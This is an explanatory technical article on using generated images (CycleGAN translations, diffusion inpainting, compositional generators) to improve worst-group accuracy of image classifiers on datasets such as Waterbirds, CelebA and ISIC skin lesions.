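# Generating images of rare subgroups to train robust classifiers

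## Rare groups, worst-group accuracy and the two ways to make missing images

Generating images of rare subgroups is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered or artificial examples. It addresses a common fault of image classifiers. If two things nearly always appear together in the training photographs, such as a seabird and the sea, a classifier may learn to recognize the wrong one. It can then be highly accurate on most pictures but fail on those that show one without the other. The training set has few such pictures, and an image generator can in principle supply more.

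The fault also occurs in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that most "butterfly" photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, also show flowers. They also cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

### Groups and the Waterbirds dataset

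Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, now the standard test dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, a share called the bias ratio.

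A group is all the images that share a class label and a value of a second attribute, here the background. The attribute is spurious when it predicts the label in the training set but does not determine it. For example, a gull in a forest is still a gull. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives their sizes.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
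|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A rule that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95% (3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds). It gets the other 240 wrong, which are the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy or worst accuracy, is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, and for this rule it is zero. On the test set, where half of each class has the unusual background, the rule gets exactly half the images right.

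A network would drift towards such a rule largely because the background is good evidence in the training set. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the probability of a label given an image as a product of three terms: one for the features that really identify the class, one for the attribute, and one for how common the class is. The attribute term divides how often the attribute occurs within the class by how often it occurs overall. In Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Water is the background in 95% of those images but in only 26% of all training images, so, ignoring the bird itself, a water background multiplies the probability of a waterbird by about 3.7, raising it from 23% to 85%. Land is even stronger evidence, since 98% of the birds on land are landbirds.

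Trained networks fall between the background rule and a classifier that recognizes the birds themselves. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

### CelebA and MetaShift

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, compared with 22,880 for blond women. The other two groups are similar in size (71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair), so almost all of the gender imbalance is in the blond class. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a gap of two percentage points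 on that group amounts to three or four images.

MetaShift provides a smaller task, telling cats from dogs, in two versions that papers do not always distinguish. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 2,276 training images, in which cats tend to appear indoors and dogs outdoors. Its smallest group has 196 images. Luo and colleagues use a version with 1,024 training images, in which cats appear with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes. A shelf background appears only in the validation and test sets. Ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% on the larger version and 64.2% on the smaller, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

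### Getting more out of the images at hand

Several remedies make no new pictures at all, and any generative method has to compete with them. All of them start from ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the network weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training images:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the network's output is for image xᵢ with label yᵢ. ERM needs no group labels. The average weights each group by its share of the data, which in Waterbirds is 73% for landbirds on land and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. A network can therefore fail on most images of waterbirds on land while barely increasing the average loss.

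Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that every group counts equally. Resampling achieves the same balance by drawing images from each group equally often. Both need a group label on every training image. Discarding images from the larger groups also balances the data, but cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images, the size of the smallest, leaves only 224 of 4,795.

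Resampling discards no images but repeats the rare ones. Over 4,795 draws, it shows about 1,200 waterbirds on land, and since the training set has only 56, each appears about 21 times. The repeats add no new species, poses or lighting. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated examples can encourage overfitting, and the results of Sagawa and colleagues show how. Their ERM network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still did badly on the worst group at test time. It had fitted the rare images without learning enough that carried over to new ones. Repeating an image 21 times has little effect once the loss on it is nearly zero.

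Reweighting can still help if strong regularization (a penalty on large network weights) or stopping training early keeps the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that, under these conditions, resampling beat ERM by a wide margin on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But it is still limited by the small number of images from rare groups.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average with the worst case:

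minimize over θ: max over groups g of the average loss on group g

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws a group and then an image from that group, multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's loss, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the network by a step proportional to that group's weight. Reweighting fixes its weights from the group counts before training, whereas this algorithm's weights change with the losses, so a small group that turns out to be easy does not keep a large weight. The method needs a group label for every training image, but not at test time.

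Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network can fit every training image. On CelebA with standard settings, both ERM and Group DRO reached nearly zero training loss in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. With strong regularization, Group DRO did better than ERM on the worst group. Even so, in the regularized Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly correct for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. This adds about eight times as much to the loss of a group with 56 images as to that of a group with 3,498.

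### What the network already knows

A classifier of this kind consists of a long feature extractor followed by one linear layer that turns features into a decision. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), is based on a different diagnosis, that the features may be fine and only the last layer weights them badly.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM networks on Waterbirds and then showed them birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test images to 93.7%. For a network trained without any rare-group images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. So the networks had learned to recognize the birds, but on ordinary images the background outweighed the bird features in their predictions. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which surely helped, although the researchers report similar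 findings on other datasets without ImageNet pretraining. However, they could not recover the real feature well on an artificial task with a perfect correlation, where the spurious feature was a simple digit and the real one was a much harder picture of a car or truck.

The procedure follows from the diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM, froze its features, and replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups have the same size. They took that set from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. They repeated this ten times with different samples and averaged the results. For Waterbirds, the balanced set has 532 images. The method needs group labels only for this small set.

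The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced it. They note that a typical validation set would be split at random from the training data, and so would be just as skewed. Last-layer retraining therefore uses rare images that an ordinary project may not have. Most other methods also benefit from the balanced set, since their users choose settings by worst-group accuracy on it. Yang and colleagues found that choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, works surprisingly well.

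If the network's features are already good enough, the generated images only need to provide a small balanced set for training the last layer. Otherwise, they must supply information about the rare group that the network could not learn from the 56 original images, which is much harder.

### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Some GANs start from an image instead of random numbers and translate it into another style or domain. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs.

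Diffusion models work by removing noise. During training, a computer adds a random amount of noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy result:

minimize over θ: the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

In this formula, z_t is the image after t steps of added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and c is any extra information the network receives. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, does this on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces computation.

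In text-to-image models, c is an encoded caption, so a user can type "a gull in a bamboo forest" and get an image that roughly matches. But the models learn from captioned photographs, and presumably few of those show gulls in bamboo forests.

Inpainting regenerates only the region of a picture that the user marks and leaves the rest unchanged. One simple way is to overwrite the unmarked area at every denoising step with the original image at the matching noise level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. The user can mark either the bird or the background and keep the other.

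A general-purpose model may also draw birds that look nothing like those in the dataset. Fine-tuning continues its training on a few example images. DreamBooth updates the model on a handful of pictures and ties them to a rare word that later prompts can use. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only the numerical code for a new word. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which takes far fewer computing resources than updating the whole model. With few examples, any of these methods may reproduce the examples too closely, leaving the generated set with little more variety than the 56 repeated images.

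### Whole pictures or edited ones

Whole-image generation creates a new picture of the rare group without starting from a particular photograph. Species, poses and scenery can therefore vary beyond the few real examples, but the image may be wrong. The generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier and put a pond in the forest, or it may draw a bird of no identifiable species, in which case the training set gains an image with a false label.

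Even correct synthetic images can do harm if they carry an artifact, a trace of the generator that lets a network distinguish them from real images, even when people can't see it. Suppose someone adds 1,001 synthetic waterbirds on land and 3,314 synthetic landbirds on water, enough to divide each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Background alone no longer predicts the class, but a network that detects the artifact can follow the background in real images and reverse it in synthetic ones. This rule correctly classifies all 4,315 synthetic images and 4,555 real ones, or 97% of the enlarged training set, compared with 95% for the background rule on the original set. All test images are real, so the network still classifies them by background, and worst-group accuracy remains zero. Balancing the group counts does not prevent this real-versus-synthetic shortcut.

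The other way is to edit real images. For example, editing can move the 1,057 waterbirds on water to land, which provides many more real birds than the 56 in the rare group. Goel and colleagues describe the aim as changing an image's subgroup while preserving its class. Much of the literature calls the result a counterfactual, loosely meaning the same picture with one thing changed. A stricter usage requires an explicit causal model.

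A faithful edit changes the intended attribute, keeps the class label true and leaves everything else alone. When an edit is meant to replace a water background, some water may remain around the bird's legs, so the image still belongs to the old group. The model may also repaint the bill along with the background, so that a gull no longer looks like a gull, or shift the colours of the whole image. If only the rare groups contain edited images, a classifier can also use the edges and textures left by the editor as a shortcut to the label, just as it can use the artifacts in fully synthetic images.

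## Translating images between subgroups with CycleGAN: CAMEL and the skin-cancer bandages

Coloured bandages are a spurious attribute in ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Experts had dealt with such markings by erasing them in Photoshop and retraining the classifier. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation*, call this extremely laborious and propose learning the edit from the data instead.

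Goel and colleagues' approach, model patching, has two stages. The first trains a model to translate images between the subgroups of one class, for example from waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land. The second retrains the classifier on each image together with its translations. They present model patching as the first form of data augmentation aimed directly at subgroup robustness. The version they tested is called CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching).

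### Translation without matched pairs

Hardly anyone has photographs of the same gull at sea and in a bamboo forest. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for this situation. One generator, G, turns images from collection A into images like those in collection B, and another, F, goes the other way. Each collection has its own discriminator. D_B gives the probability that a B image is real, and G trains against it as in any GAN:

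min over G, max over D_B: average over b of log D_B(b) + average over a of log(1 − D_B(G(a)))

A matching term trains F against D_A. The adversarial loss makes G's output look like a typical B image, but it doesn't tie the output to the input. G could turn a gull at sea into a duck in a forest and still fool the discriminator. Zhu and colleagues also found that training on this loss alone often leads the generator to produce the same output for every input.

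They therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes the pixel differences between an image and its round trip:

average of ‖F(G(a)) − a‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(b)) − b‖₁

If G replaces the gull with a duck, F has little information from which to restore the gull. An optional third term, the identity loss ‖G(b) − b‖₁, penalizes any change a generator makes to an image already in its target collection. Without it, Zhu and colleagues' generator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, because neither of the other losses ruled out a change of tint.

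CAMEL uses all three losses and passes every training image through both generators. A waterbird on water yields a synthetic version on land and a synthetic near-copy on water. For birds and faces, Goel and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each class, which helps keep the labels correct. Most birds in the land photographs are landbirds, so a translator trained on both classes could learn to add a landbird's bill whenever it moves a bird to land. When both collections contain only waterbirds, the discriminator's real examples include no landbirds.

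### Training on an image and its translations

Goel and colleagues warn that training directly on translated images can fail because artifacts may distort the class information. CAMEL's second stage instead uses the translations in a two-part loss.

The first part is a variant of Group DRO. Instead of the worst of all four groups, it takes the worst subgroup within each class and averages over the classes:

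L_SGDRO = average over classes y of (max over subgroups z of y of the average loss on z)

If landbirds on water are the hardest group overall, Group DRO concentrates on them. The class-conditional version also focuses on whichever waterbird group is harder.

The second part compares predictions. Let f(x) be the class probabilities for a real image x, f(x̃_z) those for its translation into subgroup z, and m̃ the average of f(x̃_z) over the k subgroups of the class. Goel and colleagues define a self-consistency loss L_s and a translation-consistency loss L_t, and add them to the robust objective with a strength λ:

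L_s = (1/k) Σ_z KL(f(x̃_z) ‖ m̃)

L_t = KL(f(x) ‖ m̃)

L = L_SGDRO + (λ/2) × average over x of (L_s + L_t)

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Suppose a network gives a 90% probability of being a waterbird to both a real gull on water and its synthetic copy on water, but only 30% to the translation to land. The average m̃ is then 60%, L_s is 0.21 and L_t is 0.23. With λ at 100, the value used for CAMEL's main Waterbirds result, the penalty for this one image is about 22. The ordinary loss on the real photograph is only 0.1, so a network that keeps relying on the background has a much higher total loss.

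Self-consistency compares only synthetic images, so a network could satisfy it by detecting their artifacts and making the same prediction for all of them, while still classifying real images by their background. Translation consistency is meant to prevent this by making the prediction for the real photograph agree with the average prediction for its synthetic versions. Training then penalizes the network if an artifact found only in the synthetic versions changes its prediction.

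The design also gives some protection against the real-versus-synthetic shortcut. Every training image in a translated class gets the same set of translations, whatever its group, so on the bird and face datasets a network can't predict the class just from whether an image is synthetic. But each class has its own CycleGAN, which may leave distinctive traces in the images. A network could use these traces to classify synthetic images without using the bird's features, and neither consistency loss would penalize it.

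### A theorem and its assumptions

Goel and colleagues support the loss with a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem uses coupled sets. Each contains one image from each subgroup of a class, alike in everything except the subgroup, such as the same gull at sea and in a forest. The theorem limits I(Ŷ; Z | [X]), how much the prediction Ŷ reveals about the subgroup Z within a coupled set [X]. If this is zero, the gull gets the same prediction on both backgrounds.

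The proof starts from the fact that this mutual information equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions within a coupled set. L_s is the same divergence, but measured on translations, because the real counterparts don't exist. The square root of the divergence behaves like a distance, so the direct route between two predictions is never longer than a detour. Here the detour runs from the real gull on water to the synthetic one on water, then to the synthetic one on land, and finally to the real one on land. The middle leg is √L_s. For the outer legs, Goel and colleagues use the fact that predictions can't differ by more than the images behind them do, and that an ideal discriminator's loss measures how much real and synthetic images differ. Calling those two terms L₁ and L₂ gives

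I(Ŷ; Z | [X]) ≤ average of (√L_s + √L₁ + √L₂)²

This is an upper bound on the mutual information, so reducing it to zero would force the mutual information to zero. Goel and colleagues show that adversarially training features to hide the subgroup, as some earlier methods did, minimizes a lower bound, which can reach zero while the mutual information is still positive.

The assumption of coupled sets is plausible for Waterbirds, where any bird could be on any background, but it is less obvious which man is the counterpart of a particular blond woman. Goel and colleagues note that the assumption typically fails in a training set with rare groups, and they apply it instead to a test distribution in which all subgroups are equally likely.

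A bigger gap is that the proof requires a discriminator that receives a real image and its synthetic version together and predicts which is real, whereas CycleGAN's discriminators classify images one at a time. CycleGAN's cycle and identity losses only measure pixel differences. Goel and colleagues mention that a pair-conditioned discriminator "can also be used", but they describe their experiments as using the original CycleGAN with default settings, and they don't mention such a discriminator in the instructions published with their code. The networks they trained therefore seem not to have minimized the quantity in the bound.

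Even with the right discriminator, the bound would be hard to use. An imperfect discriminator underestimates the difference between real and synthetic images, so its loss isn't a safe substitute for L₁ or L₂. An ideal discriminator given the pair would detect even the smallest flaw in the translation, and the term would rise to its maximum, log 2. The mutual information between a prediction and one of two equally likely subgroups can't exceed log 2, so the bound would rule nothing out. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining the form of the loss than for guaranteeing the result.

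The translations must also preserve the class. Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it turned photographs into label maps. The round trip can still reproduce the original photograph, because the second generator can swap the labels back. Training one CycleGAN per class reduces this risk, but a generator may still smudge a gull's bill. The consistency losses would then penalize the classifier for using the bill, and a large λ would make the penalty severe.

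Goel and colleagues measured invariance directly on the simple task of telling odd digits from even ones, with a zigzag line as the spurious attribute. They trained an extra output layer to guess the subgroup from the classifier's features. The features' estimated information about the subgroup was 0.67 for ERM, close to the maximum of 0.69, and 0.33 for Group DRO, but only 0.02 for CAMEL. This estimate measures invariance within a class as a whole, which is weaker than the property in the theorem. They don't report it for birds, faces or skin lesions.

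### Results on birds and faces

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Goel and colleagues used a ResNet-50 throughout and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| CelebA, undersampled | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| ISIC | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

On Waterbirds, CAMEL's accuracy was between 89.6% and 90.8% on all four groups. Most of its advantage over Group DRO came from landbirds on water, where accuracy rose from 83.8% with Group DRO to 90.4% with CAMEL. For waterbirds on land, the group with 56 training images, it rose from 88.2% to 89.7%, a difference of about ten of the 642 test images. Accuracy on landbirds on land, the easiest group, fell from 98.9% with ERM to 90.8% with CAMEL.

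The comparison somewhat favours CAMEL. To isolate the effect of their method, Goel and colleagues trained the classifiers without the usual random flips and crops, so Group DRO had no augmentation. They also made the task harder by keeping the whole picture, which shows more background than the centre crop Sagawa and colleagues used.

The CelebA experiment kept only 4,054 of the 71,629 women without blond hair, so about 94% of the people without blond hair were men and 94% of the blond people were women. This strengthened the spurious correlation, so the scores can't be compared with those on the full dataset. On the worst group, CAMEL's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than Group DRO's, a difference of three of the 180 blond men in the test set. Group DRO's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs, so the lead is too small to show a gain on this group. Average accuracy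 did rise from 90.9% to 92.9%.

### The missing group in the skin-lesion data

The ISIC training set has 8,062 benign images without bandages, 7,420 benign images with them, 1,843 malignant images without them, and no malignant images with them. CycleGAN can't learn to translate into a group that has no examples, so Goel and colleagues trained it to add and remove bandages using only benign images, 100 with bandages and 100 without.

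ERM and Group DRO were least accurate on malignant lesions. Accuracy on these rose from 65.6% with ERM to 78.9% with CAMEL, or about 32 more cancers detected among the 239 in the test set. (An appendix table lists the same ISIC scores as validation results, in which case the gain would be about 27 of 204.) Missing a cancer is the most serious error in a medical setting, and the gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

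However, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a classifier scores malignant lesions above benign ones, was 92.5% for both ERM and CAMEL. CAMEL may only have become more likely to label a lesion malignant, which lowering the decision threshold would also achieve. The published figures are also consistent with CAMEL having become better at distinguishing the lesions themselves. A bandage always means benign in these data, so a classifier that ignores bandages loses useful evidence and would have to distinguish the lesions better to keep the same score. The choice of settings mattered about as much as the method, since selecting models by the area under the curve reduced worst-group accuracy to 52.9% for ERM and 66.7% for CAMEL.

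None of this covers malignant lesions with bandages, where the shortcut would cause harm. To test such images, Goel and colleagues used image segmentation to cut bandages out of photographs of benign lesions and superimposed them on photographs of malignant ones. They then applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. In the example they present, the heatmap highlights the bandage for the ordinary classifier and the lesion for the patched one, which correctly classifies the lesion as malignant. They report no accuracy for this group, so the evidence that CAMEL removed the shortcut comes only from the heatmap.

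An accuracy figure would have been useful, because the loss doesn't rule out the shortcut. A classifier could use the lesion when there is no bandage and predict "benign" whenever there is one. It could label every training image correctly, and its consistency losses would also be zero, because it would give a benign lesion the same label with and without a bandage. But it would miss every cancer photographed with a bandage. The theorem doesn't rule this out either, because the malignant class has only one subgroup, with nothing to compare it to. Consistency training may still steer a network towards using the lesion.

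### How much the translations contribute

CAMEL changes both the training images and the loss. Goel and colleagues tested the images without the new loss by adding CycleGAN's translations to ordinary ERM training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, four points above ERM without the translations and twelve below CAMEL. Images from Augmented CycleGAN, a later variant, gave 63.1%, worse than using no generated images. With CAMEL's full second stage, accuracy with Augmented CycleGAN was 84.9%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the loss.

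They also varied λ and replaced the translations with other images. One alternative paired real images from different subgroups of a class. Another used ordinary augmentation, such as rotations, flips, colour changes and blanked-out patches. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Images compared by the consistency loss | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from different subgroups | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
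| Ordinary augmentation | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CycleGAN translations (CAMEL) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Both | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

At their best settings, ordinary augmentation and CycleGAN are half a point apart, and Goel and colleagues give no spread across runs for this experiment. With consistency training, flips and rotations come within a point of CAMEL, even though they don't move a bird to another background. Most of CAMEL's lead over Group DRO in the main comparison may therefore come from augmentation and a consistency loss, which Group DRO lacked. The translations do seem to add something beyond ordinary augmentation, since they left a gap of 3.1 points between the subgroups of a class, compared with 6.5, and combining the two methods gave the best score.

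The effect of the penalty λ also fits the theory. CAMEL improved as λ grew, as expected if its translations mostly preserve the class. Ordinary augmentation got worse at λ = 200, which Goel and colleagues attribute to distortions, such as colour shifts, that damage class information. But combining the two methods gave results that fell from 90.6% to 53.5%, below plain ERM, so anyone using the combination needs enough rare-group validation images to detect such a drop.

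### What CycleGAN can learn from 56 images

Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on collections of about 400 to 1,300 images, while Goel and colleagues had only 56 images of waterbirds on land. They appear to have used 56 images from each background for waterbirds and 184 from each for landbirds, although their appendix swaps the two numbers, which doesn't fit their own group counts. They trained for 4,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for Zhu and colleagues. The total number of images shown was similar, but CAMEL's discriminator was trained on the same 56 scenes repeatedly and could have memorized them.

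The task is easier than the number suggests, however. The translator only has to learn what land looks like, because the waterbird comes from the input photograph. CycleGAN is well suited to this kind of change. Zhu and colleagues found that it often succeeds at changing colour and texture but mostly fails at changing shape, such as turning a dog into a cat. Their discriminator also classifies overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels as real or fake, so each photograph provides many examples of leaves and undergrowth.

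The translator then has to work on about 1,000 images of waterbirds on water that it never saw in training, out of 1,057 in total. Zhu and colleagues noticed that translations of training images often looked better than those of new ones, and with 56 examples that difference could be large. The new backgrounds can hardly be more varied than the 56 scenes the translator learned from. Training was unstable even with 1,000 faces from each subgroup, so Goel and colleagues picked the best version of the generator by looking at samples.

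### Later ways of making the pairs

In *RealPatch*, Romiti, Inskip and colleagues object that CAMEL requires several generators that take a lot of compute to train, and that it depends on the quality of their output. They consider it impractical for a dataset with 211 classes. Their method keeps CAMEL's class-conditional objective and self-consistency loss but pairs each photograph with a similar real one that has the opposite attribute. It compares images by the features of a pretrained network and rejects poor matches. Careful matching should improve on Goel and colleagues' pairing of real images, which barely beat ERM. But the partner for a gull on water still has to come from the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

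Diffusion models can supply a closer match. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, presented at a workshop of the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference) uses one to replace the backgrounds in bird pictures. An object detector and a segmentation model find the bird's outline. FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion inpainting model, then replaces everything outside it, following four prompts that describe an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. The program pastes the original bird back in and discards any picture in which the detector no longer finds it. This keeps most of the bird's original pixels, whereas CycleGAN redraws the whole image, including the bird.

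The variants serve first to train the feature extractor, without class labels. For each bird, the network receives two variants with different backgrounds and minimizes a contrastive loss:

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the features of the two variants, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. The loss makes the features of two versions of the same bird more similar and those of different birds less similar. It aligns the features behind the predictions, whereas CAMEL aligns only the final predictions. It has no counterpart to translation consistency, since both images in each pair have synthetic backgrounds. Yadav and colleagues then train a classifier on the original and generated images, with two passes of group-balanced ERM followed by four of Group DRO. They train the early layers at a tenth of the full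 learning rate to preserve what those layers learned in the first stage.

The published group sizes leave some doubt about the training data. Yadav and colleagues write that they assign each variant to a group by its new background, but every group in their table is exactly five times its original size. The table therefore lists only 280 waterbirds on land, while counting by the backgrounds in the prompts would give about 2,200.

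Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM, 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for last-layer retraining. The lead over last-layer retraining, which generates no images, is smaller than the variation between runs. That lead was also small on a fox-and-wolf task with unfamiliar test scenes (87.4% against 87.3%). The advantage was clearer on a small version of MetaShift, at 81.7% against 78.3% for the best competitor.

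Without the contrastive stage, which uses the pairing, the Waterbirds score fell by 2.9 points to 89.6%, so adding the generated pictures and training with Group DRO did no better than Group DRO on real photographs. Giving all layers the same learning rate lowered the score by 6.7 points. Yadav and colleagues don't report results for the full training recipe with ordinary augmentations in place of the generated backgrounds. In 2020, CycleGAN's advantage nearly disappeared in that comparison.

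## Composing shape, texture and background: Counterfactual Generative Networks

CycleGAN learns what a group looks like from examples, so it can't generate images of a group that has none. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) avoids this problem by learning the parts of an image instead of the groups. Its generator, the CGN, has separate modules for an object's shape, its texture and the background, and each takes its own class label. A user can therefore combine a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, even though the training data contain no such animal.

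### Independent mechanisms

The design assumes that images come from independent mechanisms, modules that work separately, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. Sauer and Geiger write them as a structural causal model, a set of equations for what determines what:

m = f_shape(y₁, u₁)

f = f_text(y₂, u₂)

b = f_bg(y₃, u₃)

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

Here m is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f is a foreground filled with the object's texture, b is a background without the object, and x is the finished picture. Each y is a class label, each u is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

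The labels can still be perfectly correlated in the data. Photographs of penguins mostly combine a penguin's outline and plumage with ice, but the model assumes that changing y₃ alone would put the same penguin somewhere else. A generator built as a single network doesn't offer this control. Sauer and Geiger trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, on digits whose colour depended on the digit. Varying any of these numbers changed shape and colour together, so if every zero in the training set is red, such a model can't draw a green one.

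Sauer and Geiger call the generated images counterfactual because they hold the noise fixed and change the labels. The method takes no real photograph as input, so it generates whole images.

### Three copies of BigGAN

For ImageNet, each module starts as a copy of BigGAN, a GAN trained to generate images of all 1,000 classes. Each copy is then fine-tuned to generate only its own part of the image. Another BigGAN stays unchanged and supplies the target images, so this training uses no real photographs. At each training step, all of the networks receive the same label and noise, and a reconstruction loss penalizes differences between the unchanged BigGAN's image and the composed one, both in pixels and in the features of a pretrained network.

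Each module has its own loss because the reconstruction loss alone wouldn't separate shape, texture and background. If the mask were 1 everywhere, the texture module could keep generating complete BigGAN images and match the target perfectly.

The shape module passes its output through U2-Net, a pretrained network that outlines the most prominent object in a picture. One term pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, and another is meant to penalize masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image. (The published formula would actually push every mask towards exactly 10%, which looks like a slip.)

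For texture, the program cuts 36 small patches from the area where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a six-by-six grid and enlarges the grid to full size. The grid destroys the object's outline but keeps details such as an eye. The loss penalizes differences between the grid and the texture module's output. The background module's output also goes through U2-Net, but this time the loss penalizes any prominent object. During training the object shrinks and disappears, and the module fills the gap.

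This separation makes the images less realistic. On the Inception score, which is higher for recognizable and varied images, BigGAN reached 202.9 and the full CGN 130.2. Switching off the texture loss raised the CGN's score to 198.4, but the mask then covered 90% of the image, because the texture module was again generating nearly the whole image.

### One picture with three labels

One of the published pictures has the shape of a German shepherd, the texture of a king penguin and the background of a bittern, a marsh bird. The mask m is 1 inside the dog's outline, where pixels come from the penguin texture, and 0 outside it, where they come from the bittern's background. Where m is 0.5, for example along a soft edge, the two contribute equally.

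The classifier is a ResNet-50 with three output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. For this picture, the shape head receives the label "German shepherd", the texture head "king penguin" and the background head "bittern". Because Sauer and Geiger draw the three labels independently, the texture and background of a generated picture give no information about the shape head's label.

Half of each training batch consists of real photographs, which have only one label. For these, Sauer and Geiger average the outputs of the three heads. The final classifier uses the same average, so texture and background still influence its predictions. The loss would also allow a shortcut in which the network detects BigGAN's artifacts and separates the cues in generated images but still mixes them in real ones.

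### Digits with misleading colours

Sauer and Geiger first tested the idea on three variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour, with slight variation. Double-coloured MNIST also gives each digit a background colour. Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped textures on the digit and veined textures on the background. The test sets assign colours and textures at random, so a classifier that relies on them alone scores 10%. For these simpler images, the CGN trains from scratch, and a second texture module draws the background.

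| Training method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real images and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization, 5 environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Real images and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary GAN reproduced the correlation, so its images barely helped. Invariant risk minimization selects features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. It therefore needed versions of the data in which the correlation ranged from 90% to 100%, and with only two environments it scored 11.3% on Wildlife MNIST.

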